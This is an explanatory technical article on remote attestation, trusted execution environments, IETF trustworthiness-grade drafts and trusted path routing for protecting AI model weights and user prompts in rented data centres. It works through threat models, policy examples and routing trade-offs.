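# Remote attestation and trust-based routing for protecting model weights and inference traffic

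## What attestation proves and what there is to protect

Remote attestation lets a device prove facts about its hardware and software to a party that does not control it. The device measures the software it loads and signs the measurements with a key that its chip maker has certified. The other party compares the measurements with those an uncompromised device would produce. Trust-based routing uses the result to decide which routers may carry sensitive data and which servers may receive it.

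AI companies have two kinds of data to protect with attestation. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's involvement. The prompts and answers may include users' private information, such as medical details, unpublished code or business plans.

### A model in a rented data centre

Suppose a company has trained a large language model and rents servers in another company's data centre. It sends the encrypted weights there over networks owned by several other companies. Once the model is running, users send prompts there and receive answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security firm and an AI developer, distinguishes three parties: the model owner, the data owner (here the user) and the service provider that supplies the machines. The model owner wants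 to hide the weights from the other two, and the user wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The provider wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers.

Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but not during computation. Running a model consists largely of multiplying the user's input by the model's weights, which number from hundreds of billions to a few trillion in the largest models, and this normally requires the unencrypted values. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for interactive use of large models. Both the weights and the prompts therefore have to be readable at some point inside the data centre.

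Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a research sketch rather than an account of a finished product, is fairly exact about where. A prompt arrives encrypted at an API server, the machine that handles users' requests. The API server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens (the units of text that the model works on), encrypts it again and passes it to the inference server. There a small program called the loader decrypts it and feeds it to the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. The answer leaves the loader encrypted and returns through the API server. The weights have a simpler route, since only the loader decrypts them and they never leave it. If the rented data centre follows this layout, the exposure looks like this:

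| Place | Weights | Prompts and answers | Who could read them there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' networks | encrypted | encrypted | nobody without the keys, though a network operator sees addresses, sizes and timing |
| Storage in the data centre | encrypted | not kept | nobody without the keys |
| API server | absent | readable | a host administrator if memory is unprotected; someone with physical access; anyone who exploits flawed software |
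| Loader on the inference server | readable | readable | the same people |
| Accelerator | readable | readable | the same people, with the link from the CPU as a further place to listen |

The last row depends on the hardware. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data inside their own protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which only the accelerator holds the key, and the CPU forwards data it cannot read. In another, the CPU decrypts the data in its own protected area and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. Accelerators without such features have to rely on the protection of the CPU they are attached to. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the techniques for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. It said that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software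 that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

The table lists four adversaries, and stopping them takes quite different defences. The network operator runs the routers between the model owner, the users and the data centre, and handles only encrypted packets. The host administrator controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, as does an outsider who has broken into either. On an ordinary machine, that control is enough to read everything. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can see both weights and user context unencrypted, whatever protections the application contains.

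A person with physical access can bypass the software and attack the hardware directly. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading them out, from active ones, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory. Memory encryption counters passive attacks, but Intel and AMD both exclude active attacks from the protection they promise, and researchers have carried them out with equipment costing less than $1,000. RAND's short explainer *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* nevertheless repeats a vendor's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", a claim the chip makers do not make. This lack of protection against active attacks matters particularly for model weights, because RAND's report on securing them, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise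 it, calls for protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels.

The remaining threat is flawed software. The loader has to read the weights and prompts to do its job. If it also writes them to a log, or has a bug that lets an outsider extract them, the isolation around it does not help.

### Measuring and signing

In remote attestation, a measurement is a hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Routers and many servers record measurements of the software they load in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores the hashes and signs them on request.

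*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes the procedure for a router. When the router starts, its firmware hashes the boot loader and sends the hash to the TPM before running the boot loader. The boot loader does the same for the operating system kernel, and the kernel may do the same for the programs it starts. The TPM keeps the hashes in eight to twenty-four registers. Software can only "extend" a register, not write a chosen value into it. Intel's documentation describes extending as joining the old value to the new hash and storing the hash of the result.

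new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two strings stand end to end. After three programs with hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃, a register that started at r₀ holds

H( H( H(r₀ ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂ ) ‖ m₃ ).

A malicious second program would have changed m₂, and with it the final value. The program could not then return the register to the expected value, because a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find an input that would do so. The final value also depends on the order of loading, so loading A and then B gives a different result from loading B and then A.

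Operating systems start many programs in no fixed order, so a register often has no single correct final value. The device therefore also keeps an event log, which lists everything it measured. The log isn't signed and doesn't need to be, because anyone can repeat the calculation from its entries and check the result against the register.

When a verifier requests evidence, the TPM puts its register values and a random number from the verifier into a structure called a quote, and signs it with its attestation key. The random number guards against replay of an old quote. The private half of the key never leaves the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer authenticates the public half. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recomputes the register values from the log, and compares the log entries with reference values, which are the hashes that the software's supplier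 has published for genuine releases. If any of these checks fails, Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device.

The verifier has to trust the code that makes the first measurement, because no earlier program measures it. The scheme also mainly covers startup, and continuous inspection of running programs is outside its scope. *TPM Boot Integrity*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of defensive techniques, notes that the TPM is not responsible for acting on the measurements. A router with the wrong software can therefore boot and forward packets until someone reads its evidence and removes it.

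A TPM also doesn't stop an administrator from reading a server's memory, even when the server's quote is perfect. Preventing this takes a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read by ordinary means. Early TEEs held a single process, but newer ones hold a whole virtual machine. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, one design goal of the newer TEEs is that this virtual machine should work like any other, except that its operator cannot see inside.

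Rezabek and colleagues set out how the evidence comes about in Intel's version, TDX. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key of its own, which the hypervisor cannot obtain.
2. The hardware hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine into one register. Four further registers can record what loads later, by the same extend rule as in a TPM.
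3. Software inside the virtual machine supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, called report data. These may hold the verifier's random number or the hash of an encryption key.
4. A separate isolated program from Intel, the quoting enclave, signs the measurements and the report data with its attestation key. The signed package is again called a quote.
5. A second Intel enclave has already vouched for that attestation key, using a key derived from secrets in the processor and from its current security version. Intel issues the certificate for this processor key.

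A verifier traces the chain from the quote back through the attestation key and the processor's key to Intel, then compares the measurements with reference values. The details vary between chipmakers. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, hashes the virtual machine at launch but lacks registers for what loads afterwards, so its evidence covers less of what the machine loads.

### Who checks, and who acts

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a common vocabulary for these exchanges that doesn't depend on any particular chip or protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The attester, the device in question, produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which may be a yes or no or a set of grades. The relying party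 acts on the result, for example by sending data or releasing a key.

Organisations fill some of the supporting roles. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider publishes the expected hashes. The verifier's owner and the relying party's owner each write the policy that their side applies, so a verifier may accept a server that the relying party rejects, perhaps because the relying party accepts only machines on its own list.

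In the rented data centre, the inference server is the attester. One relying party is the model owner's key service, which holds the key to the weights and releases it only to a server that passes attestation. Until then, whoever stores the encrypted weights cannot use them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted package as inert until it reaches an attested TEE. This arrangement is close to a use case in RFC 9334, in which a manufacturer protects a machine learning model on devices that its customers own. Another relying party is the user's software, which should check the server before it sends a prompt.

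One organisation can hold several roles in attestation. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the company's encrypted service runs in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier. The verifier is independent of Cohere and the cloud operator, but if the processor is also Intel's, the same company has made the chip, certified its key and judged its evidence.

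Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns for passing the messages. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result.

A passport suits a router with many neighbours, because the verifier does its work once and the neighbours need to understand only the format of the result. The risk is that the router has changed since the verifier checked it. To stop one device from presenting another's passport, the draft standard *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) requires the attester to add its own signature over the verifier's. The background check suits the key service, which makes few but serious decisions and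 can contact a verifier for each one. However, it passes the raw evidence through the relying party, and that evidence may reveal which software versions a machine runs. A single server may well use both patterns, a passport to join the network and a background check to obtain the weights.

### Two meanings of "path"

Descriptions of trusted routing often conflate the choice of routers that carry the packets with the choice of server that decrypts them, though the two decisions have little in common. The word "routing" adds to the confusion because engineers also use it when software picks an inference server to handle a request.

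Sending a request to the wrong server can expose more than sending it through a hostile router. Routers on the way to the data centre forward encrypted packets. The operator of a hostile router can record, delay or drop those packets and see who is communicating with whom and how much, but cannot read the prompt. The server at the destination holds the decryption key. If the wrong server receives the request and can decrypt it, the prompt is exposed even if every router was trustworthy.

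Routers and inference servers therefore provide different evidence. Routers typically use a TPM to prove that they started the intended software, and Fedorkow and colleagues allow for neighbouring routers that challenge one another directly, taking turns as attester and verifier. Inference servers need a TEE because they have to hide readable data from their own administrators. Google Cloud's software for encrypting prompts, for example, sets up an attested connection between the user's application and the server's TEE, so that only this server can decrypt the prompts. This protection depends wholly on the choice of server, and the routers in between do not have to be trustworthy. Conversely, attesting every router on a path provides no evidence about the machine at the end of it.

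### What a valid signature shows

If the inference server returns a quote with a valid signature and valid certificates, this proves only that a key certified by the chip maker signed the quote's measurements and report data. Any further conclusion depends on other assumptions, starting with the assumption that the key is still inside the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge evidence, and a forged quote passes the same checks as a real one.

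The signature lets a verifier establish that the software is the known version, but not that this version is free of flaws. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that trusted computing guarantees a program's behaviour only if the program is correctly constructed. A loader that mistakenly copies every prompt into a log file still produces the expected hash, because the mistake is part of the program its developers measured and published. An attacker who exploits a bug to take over a running program need not change the registers either, since they record what the machine loaded. People have to read the code to judge whether the known version should be trusted with the weights.

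Attestation also does not show that the machine is physically secure. A TDX or SEV-SNP quote identifies a genuine processor and the code on it but, as Rezabek and colleagues stress, carries no evidence of where the processor is. It could be in a guarded data centre or on the workbench of someone who has attached a device to the memory bus. The customers of an AI service know less about this than the service itself, which knows whom it rents from. Routers have a similar weakness. Fedorkow and colleagues note that if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may be indistinguishable from the real one.

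Finally, a valid signature does not show that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the connection. A compromised server can obtain a quote from a healthy server and pass it on as its own, so the protocol has to tie the evidence to the connection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the user's laptop agrees on a shared secret with the TEE before carrying out attestation. With TDX, the server can put the hash of its public encryption key in the report data, so that the signature also covers the key and the user can compare it with the key in use on the connection. Routers under the scheme of Fedorkow and colleagues carry two certificates with the same serial number from the same manufacturer, one for the key that secures the connection and one for the key that signs the quote. A mismatch between the certificates may mean that the quote came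 from another device.

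## How a verifier grades a device

Voit and colleagues propose that a verifier, after checking a device's evidence, report a trustworthiness vector rather than a yes or a no. The vector is a set of up to eight grades, each for one aspect of the device. The relying party decides which grades are good enough for its purpose.

Their draft is unfinished, and its security considerations section still holds only placeholder text. Version 10, of May 2026, expires on 19 November 2026 because IETF drafts are valid for six months at most. Developers use the grades anyway. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message that carries the vector, and Trustee, an open-source verifier and key service, issues its results in that format. NVIDIA's *Attestation* names Trustee as the verifier for AI workloads on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

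### Eight claims and four tiers

Voit and colleagues call each grade a trustworthiness claim. The table gives the main codes they define for each.

| Claim | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| configuration | 2: known and approved; 3: no known vulnerabilities | 32: known vulnerabilities; 36: security settings unavailable to the verifier | 96: unacceptable vulnerabilities |
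| executables (programs in memory) | 2: only approved programs, during and after startup; 3: only approved programs, during startup | 32: all recognised, but some have known flaws; 33: some not recognised | 96: contraindicated programs present |
| file-system | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: contraindicated files |
| hardware (including firmware) | 2: genuine | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: not recognised, though it should be |
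| instance-identity | 2: recognised, not known to be compromised | none specific to this claim | 96: key belongs to an untrustworthy device; 97: not recognised, though it should be |
| runtime-opaque | 2: memory encrypted and hidden from the operating system, hypervisor and other programs | 32: memory hidden from other programs, but not from the operator | 96: memory unacceptably visible |
| sourced-data | 2: all essential input comes from devices with affirming grades | 32: input from unattested devices, or devices with warnings | 96: input from contraindicated devices |
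| storage-opaque | 2: stored secrets encrypted with keys that never leave the hardware | 32: encrypted, without hardware-backed keys | 96: some secrets unencrypted |

Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, the range of a signed 8-bit integer. Numbers from 2 upwards stand for reasons the standard defines, and numbers from −2 downwards stand for reasons a vendor or operator defines. The numbers fall into four trustworthiness tiers.

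| Tier | Standard reasons | Non-standard reasons | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 and −1 | – | the verifier makes no assertion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | the verifier supports this aspect of the device |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | the verifier has a reservation |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | the verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

A few codes mean the same thing in every claim. Codes 31, 95 and 127 are generic reasons for the three tiers in which the verifier makes an assertion, and 99 means that a cryptographic check of the evidence failed.

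A verifier reports only one number per claim, and if several fit, it must choose one from the worst tier that applies. For example, if a server is running one program that the verifier doesn't recognise and another that it knows to be malicious, both 33 and 96 describe the server's executables, so the verifier must report 96. Within a tier, a standard reason takes precedence over a non-standard one.

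This second rule limits the use of private codes. A verifier and a relying party might agree that −40 under "hardware" means a firmware flaw that only someone with physical access can exploit. But the verifier still has to report 32, because 32 covers every known vulnerability in genuine hardware. The verifier can explain the flaw only in supplementary evidence attached to the result.

### Why the claims are few and coarse

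Voit and colleagues' main reason is that a relying party may meet many different chips and verifiers. An Intel server, an AMD server and a router with a TPM produce quite different evidence. If each verifier translated this evidence into its own detailed vocabulary, every relying party would need policies for every vocabulary. Voit and colleagues want the verifier to handle this complexity. They expect that if there were a long list of similar claims, different verifiers would support different ones, and the relying party would have to reconcile them.

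The drafters also admit a code only if it could change what a relying party does. The relying party can only allow or refuse the connection, direct it to a particular part of the system, or apply a restriction such as a rate limit. A distinction that affects none of these actions would leave developers guessing at its purpose. Each code also needs an explicit definition. Without one, the drafters argue, verifiers would avoid the hard decisions and append raw data that the relying party could do little with.

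An early version, IETF's *Attestation Results* (2021), had thirteen yes-or-no claims, such as "hw-authentic" and "hw-verification-fail", and no grade for genuine hardware with a known flaw. The warning tier fills that gap, although it gives minor and serious flaws the same number.

### Three machines under a strict and a lenient policy

A verifier might have to grade a router with a TPM, a TEE server whose processor firmware has a known flaw, and a second TEE server running a program the verifier doesn't recognise. Nothing else is wrong with any of them.

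To grade the router, the verifier can follow Voit and colleagues' procedure for TPMs. It first checks that it has enough fresh, signed evidence. It then appraises the hardware and firmware, the device's identity and the loaded programs, in that order, and stops early if it can give the hardware or the programs neither an affirming grade nor a warning. The router passes each step, but its measurements cover only startup, so the verifier grades its executables 3 instead of 2.

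The flawed firmware gives the first server a 32 for hardware. The unknown program gives the second server a 33 for executables. Both servers run their software in encrypted memory, which earns them a 2 for "runtime-opaque". Leaving out the other four claims, the vectors are:

| Claim | Router with TPM | TEE server with flawed firmware | TEE server with unknown program |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardware | 2 | 32 | 2 |
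| instance-identity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| executables | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| runtime-opaque | no claim | 2 | 2 |

A strict policy could require affirming grades for hardware, identity and executables, while a lenient one could also accept warnings for these claims. Neither would accept a missing grade. A relying party that intends to send model weights would also require an affirming grade for "runtime-opaque", because the weights will be readable in the machine's memory.

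| Policy | Router with TPM | TEE server with flawed firmware | TEE server with unknown program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | accept | reject | reject |
| Lenient | accept | accept | accept |
| Strict, with runtime-opaque | reject | reject | reject |
| Lenient, with runtime-opaque | reject | accept | accept |
| Warning allowed for hardware only, with runtime-opaque | reject | accept | reject |

The router's grade is good enough for forwarding encrypted packets, but it fails every policy for receiving model weights. Neighbouring routers can use such grades to decide which links carry sensitive traffic.

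The lenient policy for weights is dangerous because it treats the two servers alike. An unrecognised program inside the protected memory could be a harmless new release or one written to steal the weights, and the TEE would hide either from the server's administrator. The firmware flaw may be tolerable, depending on what it lets an attacker do. The policy in the last row can treat the servers differently because it can set a separate threshold for each claim.

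A single overall grade would not allow this. The message format of Fossati and colleagues includes an overall status that cannot be better than the worst claim in the vector, so both servers would receive a "warning". A relying party may ask for the status without the vector, but Fossati and colleagues recommend against it because omitting the vector lowers the quality of the result.

Policies in real software range more widely than these. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the documentation for the project that develops Trustee, the default policy releases a secret to any machine whose evidence comes from an actual TEE. It makes no guarantee about the machine's hardware or software state, so it would accept both servers, as well as a server running known malware. A built-in alternative requires an affirming status and would reject both servers. The project recommends ideally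 releasing secrets only to machines with that status, but an operator has to select that policy.

### Why a TPM alone cannot support "runtime-opaque"

"Runtime-opaque" concerns who can read a program's memory while it runs. A TPM only records and signs hashes, so it doesn't encrypt that memory or restrict access to it.

Suppose the administrator of a server with only a TPM uses a debugging tool from the approved operating system to copy the weights out of memory. Every program on the machine is still approved, so the quote matches the reference values as it did before the theft. The verifier therefore has no evidence that the memory is private.

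Voit and colleagues therefore mark "runtime-opaque" as not applicable to devices that have only a TPM, and they think a relying party is right to reject the claim if a verifier makes it anyway. Such a claim can only come from a mistake or a compromised verifier. If the key service in the rented data centre accepted the claim, it would give the weights' key to a server whose administrator could then read the weights.

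In the draft's procedure, the relying party removes any claims that the hardware cannot support from the vector before applying its policy. To do this, it has to know what kind of hardware produced the evidence, so the draft advises it to require proof of the hardware type. It keeps the remaining claims, although a verifier that has vouched for something without evidence is arguably unreliable on those too.

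For TEEs, by contrast, "runtime-opaque" is implicit in the signature under the draft, so a verifier may omit it and the relying party should still assume it. This is risky for the server with flawed firmware. If the flaw lets an administrator read protected memory, the relying party would still infer an affirming grade from the type of chip, unless the verifier explicitly reports 96. A policy for weights therefore has to consider both the hardware grade and "runtime-opaque".

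### When the number ranges disagree

A number is useful only if both sides assign it to the same tier, and the drafts set different tier boundaries. *Trusted Path Routing* (Birkholz, Voit and colleagues, 2025), which proposes choosing routers by these grades, ends the warning tier at 63 and starts the contraindicated tier at 64. Version 10 of the grading draft ends the warning tier at 95 and starts the contraindicated tier at 96.

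The lower boundary is left over from an earlier version of the grading draft, an IETF working copy from August 2021 that used 64 as the basic contraindicated code for every claim. By December 2021, Voit and colleagues had moved the boundary to 96. The routing draft of July 2025 reflects only part of this change. Its codes for hardware, identity and executables use 96, but its code for an unacceptable configuration is still 64.

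An old value of 64 could pass a lenient policy as follows:

1. A verifier built from the routing draft finds that a router's settings expose it to unacceptable vulnerabilities, and reports 64 for configuration.
2. A neighbouring router built from version 10 receives the result. Version 10 defines no specific meaning for 64 under configuration.
3. Version 10 permits a relying party that doesn't know how to handle a claim to act on its tier. The value 64 lies between 32 and 95, so the neighbour treats it as a warning.
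4. The neighbour's policy tolerates warnings, and it accepts the router.

The signature on the result is valid throughout. A policy that requires an affirming configuration would still reject the router. Non-standard values from −65 to −96 shift in the same way. They count as contraindicated under the routing draft and as warnings under version 10.

An error in the opposite direction reduces capacity but not secrecy. A verifier built from version 10 may report 95, the generic warning, and a router built from the routing draft would then exclude the device as contraindicated.

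The meaning of the value 1 has changed more. In the December 2021 version it was the best grade, and under executables it meant that the device had loaded only approved programs during and after startup. In version 10 it means that the evidence contains elements the verifier cannot evaluate. A relying party still running code from 2021 would treat this value as full approval, even under a strict policy.

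Smaller shifts already appear in the documentation of current software. A sample policy from Confidential Containers requires a value of exactly 2 for executables, which it explains as approved programs during startup. Version 10 assigns 3 to that state. A sample verifier policy in Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, a documentation page on trust values, policies and secrets, also assigns 3 when the launch measurement matches. A server graded 3 under Red Hat's policy would fail the Confidential Containers policy, even though the server is in the state that policy describes.

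The harm the mismatch at 64 could do depends on who has implemented the routing draft. Birkholz and colleagues proposed it without the backing of an IETF working group and let it expire in January 2026. The encoding also has a more general weakness because the vector has no field for the version its numbers follow. The message format of Fossati and colleagues helps because it requires a tag identifying the format's version and states the overall tier separately. A verifier that used 64 for "contraindicated" would report that tier alongside the number, and a relying party that checked both would detect the contradiction.

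### What a grade leaves open

The tiers are ordered from affirming through warning to contraindicated, but the numbers within each tier are only labels. A hardware grade of 64 would not be twice as bad as 32, and 99, a failed cryptographic check, isn't milder than 127, the generic contraindication. Software that accepted every value below 32 would admit −128, which is contraindicated, and −1, which means the verifier malfunctioned.

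A grade also doesn't measure how likely a device is to be compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that each router with affirming grades has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden compromise, independent of the others. A path of ten such routers then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 per cent, chance of including at least one compromised router, but its worst grade is still "affirming", the same as for a single router. To estimate its risk, a relying party needs information that the vector doesn't contain, such as how often routers of that kind are compromised.

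The grades also depend on judgements that the relying party cannot check. A configuration with "known vulnerabilities" gets 32 and one with "unacceptable" vulnerabilities gets 96, but each verifier decides which vulnerabilities are unacceptable, so two honest verifiers could grade the same server differently. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but their draft does not cover proof of how a verifier reached a particular grade. Fossati and colleagues make some auditing possible. Their message must identify the verifier's software, and it may list the policies applied and include the original evidence. Including the evidence reduces privacy, so they want operators to be able to switch it off.

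A grade of "none", with the value 0, means that the evidence was insufficient for a conclusion, good or bad. A relying party should treat it exactly like a missing claim, but a careless policy can confuse it with a good grade. Fossati and colleagues note that a claim may be missing because it doesn't apply to the device or because nobody had the information. In one of their examples, the verifier recognises the identity of a confidential virtual machine on an Arm processor but may not have the correct hashes for the program inside, so it makes no claim about executables. The overall status is still "affirming", so the relying party has to do its own check of the program before releasing the weights. Otherwise, it may give them to a program that nobody has examined.

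A policy that only excludes contraindicated devices has a similar gap, because it accepts a device about which the verifier has concluded nothing. The drafters' sample policy closes this gap by also listing claims that must be affirming. Red Hat's sample addresses it in the verifier by starting every machine at 33 for executables, 97 for hardware and 36 for configuration, so a machine that matches no reference value is contraindicated instead of ungraded.

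Even an affirming grade from a careful verifier covers only what the verifier knows. Suppose researchers publish the firmware flaw in the example on a Tuesday. The server's hardware grade is 2 on Monday and 32 on Wednesday, after the verifier has updated its policy. The server is equally vulnerable on both days, and an attacker who already knew of the flaw could have exploited it on Monday while every grade was affirming. The routing draft acknowledges that some exploits may not be visible in a router's evidence. A thief with a stolen attestation key can also obtain affirming grades for a machine that deserves none. The grading draft defines no mechanism for a grade to expire, so a relying party that still holds Monday's result has to decide for itself when to stop trusting it.

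## Routing sensitive traffic over attested routers

A network operator can use trustworthiness grades to keep sensitive traffic away from routers whose grades are too low. The routing draft by Birkholz and colleagues calls this Trusted Path Routing and applies it inside a single operator's network. Neighbouring routers exchange grades, and each decides whether the link between them qualifies. The qualifying links and the devices on them form the trusted topology, and sensitive packets travel only within it.

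### From a quote to a trusted link

The draft takes six steps to decide whether a router's neighbour may send it sensitive packets.

1. The router's TPM signs a quote, and the router sends it to the verifier. The draft recommends that the verifier subscribe to a stream of this evidence, because a verifier that polls at intervals learns of a changed measurement later.
2. The verifier grades the router. It must be able to grade at least hardware, identity and executables. It then signs a package containing the router's public attestation key, the trustworthiness vector, the register values, and readings from the TPM's clock and restart counters, and writes this package to the router.
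3. The neighbour begins to authenticate the link and sends the router a new random number.
4. The router's TPM signs a second quote that includes this number. The router sends the neighbour the new quote together with the verifier's package.
5. The neighbour checks the random number, the verifier's signature, the match between the old and new register values, and the signature on the new quote. If any check fails, it treats the router as ungraded. Otherwise it accepts the vector, minus any claims that it doesn't accept from this verifier.
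6. The neighbour labels the link according to the vector and announces the label to the rest of the network.

The draft calls the message in step 4 a stamped passport. The second quote serves as the router's own signature, which stops another device from presenting the passport. It also shows that the TPM still holds the register values that the verifier graded. (A timing rule covers changes in the TPM's state since then.)

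Routers exchange stamped passports over 802.1X or MACsec before any ordinary traffic crosses the link. 802.1X authenticates a device when it connects to a network port, and MACsec encrypts the traffic on a single link. Both re-authenticate at intervals, so steps 3 and 4 repeat without the verifier. A short verifier outage therefore need not bring down the trusted topology.

Two manufacturers could not yet build compatible routers from the draft. It leaves the compact encoding of the passport to a later version, and the section titled "My Section" contains only placeholder text. In step 5, where the neighbour accepts the vector, the draft also cites item 2.1 (the attestation key) instead of item 2.2 (the vector).

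### Steering the traffic

The operator's customer lists the sensitive subnets (ranges of IP addresses) whose traffic needs protection. In the rented data centre, these could be the addresses of the inference servers and of the storage that receives the weights. Routers at the edge of the network send packets to or from these addresses into the trusted topology. Selecting traffic by subnet is coarse, because a weights upload and a routine status check to the same server get the same treatment. The protection also covers only the part of the route inside this operator's network.

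The topology may include devices that have no grade, as long as they can't read the packets. For example, a switch can forward encrypted frames between two attested routers without access to the traffic's IP addresses. The draft calls such devices transparently-transited devices.

The draft uses Flex-Algo, an existing internet standard, to calculate routes. Routers in one network normally share information about their links and compute the shortest path to each destination. The standard, *IGP Flexible Algorithm* by Psenak, Hegde and colleagues, lets an operator define further calculations, numbered 128 to 255, each with its own metric and link restrictions. Operators attach labels called colours to links, and a definition can exclude links with a certain colour or include only those links. Each router removes the links that break the rules and computes the shortest path over the rest. All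 participating routers must use the same definition, or packets could travel in circles.

A definition that includes only links coloured "affirmed" is safer than one that excludes links coloured "untrusted". Under the exclusion rule, a new link without a colour is eligible even though nobody has graded the router behind it. The inclusion rule keeps that link out until its router passes attestation. A policy should list the claims that must be affirming for the same reason.

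Each router colours a link according to its own assessment of the neighbour, so the two ends may colour it differently. The draft's diagram includes a link in the topology only where both ends accept each other. A newer IETF standard, *IGP Flexible Algorithms Reverse Affinity Constraint*, helps enforce this by letting a definition exclude a link based on the colours set for the opposite direction.

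### A fast route and a trusted route

Suppose encrypted prompts enter an operator's network at router A and exit at router D on their way to the data centre. The fastest route runs through router B and takes 10 ms, but router B has a known firmware flaw, so its hardware grade is a warning. A slower route, through routers C and E, takes 14 ms, and all the routers on it have affirming grades.

| Route | Delay | Worst grade |
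|---|---|---|
| A–B–D | 4 + 6 = 10 ms | warning |
| A–C–E–D | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 ms | affirming |

A hard rule allows only routes on which every router has affirming grades. A best-available rule picks the route whose lowest-graded router has the highest grade, and breaks ties by speed. While everything works, both rules choose the 14 ms route, which adds 4 ms in each direction. They differ when something goes wrong with that route.

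| Situation | Hard rule | Best-available rule |
|---|---|---|
| All routers working | A–C–E–D, 14 ms | A–C–E–D, 14 ms |
| C fails | no route | A–B–D, 10 ms |
| C's grade falls to warning | no route | A–B–D, 10 ms |
| C fails and B's grade falls to contraindicated | no route | A–B–D, 10 ms |

The last row shows that a best-available rule needs a minimum trust level. Without one, when no better route is left, the rule sends prompts through a router that the verifier has rated untrustworthy.

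Flex-Algo implements the hard rule. In networks that forward packets by MPLS labels, as many large networks do, Psenak and colleagues require routers to drop traffic if no path satisfies the definition. Backup paths must meet the same restrictions as the main path, so a link failure cannot divert packets through B. They also warn that the restrictions can split a network into parts that cannot reach each other under one definition, even though ordinary traffic still flows between them. They advise building enough redundancy for each definition in use, which in the example means a second affirmed route from A to D.

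An operator who prefers the best-available rule has to construct it. One way is to define two calculations, one that allows only affirmed links and one that also allows links with warnings, and configure the edge routers to use the second when the first has no route. This also provides the floor, because neither calculation allows contraindicated links. Another way is to keep B's links in the calculation but advertise their delay as 16,777,215, the value that marks a link of last resort, but this would also push other low-delay traffic off those links. *Trusted Path Routing using Remote Attestation* (Voit, 2020), the first version of the proposal, described an alternative in which a central controller picks whole paths. Such a controller could apply either rule.

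If an attacker has compromised B and can knock out C, the best-available rule sends the traffic to B, while under the hard rule the attacker can only cause an outage. A transfer of weights can usually wait an hour, so the hard rule does little harm there. Users waiting for answers notice an outage at once, and their prompts are encrypted on either route, so an operator might reasonably accept warnings for their traffic. The customer should know which rule applies, because they can't see a fallback from outside the network.

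### The cost of partial deployment

Every router that can read the packets' contents has to qualify, so a single old router disqualifies a path. If a share p of routers qualify, independently of one another, a path of n routers qualifies with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 35 per cent.

Having several paths to choose from makes it more likely that at least one qualifies. The last column below gives this probability for three paths that share no routers.

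| Share of routers that qualify | One ten-router path | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 6% | 16% |
| 90% | 35% | 72% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

An operator therefore gains little from upgrading routers at random until nearly all of them qualify, and would do better to upgrade all the routers on a few important routes first. Encrypting packets so that some devices can't read them also helps. If four of the ten devices on a path handle only encrypted frames, only six have to qualify, and the chance that the path qualifies rises to 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent.

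Routers run by the same operator tend to qualify together, because operators tend to buy many routers from the same manufacturer and update them together. Suppose the ten routers belong to three operators, and each operator has upgraded either all of its routers or none. If 90 per cent of operators have upgraded, the path qualifies with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent, about twice the figure for independent routers.

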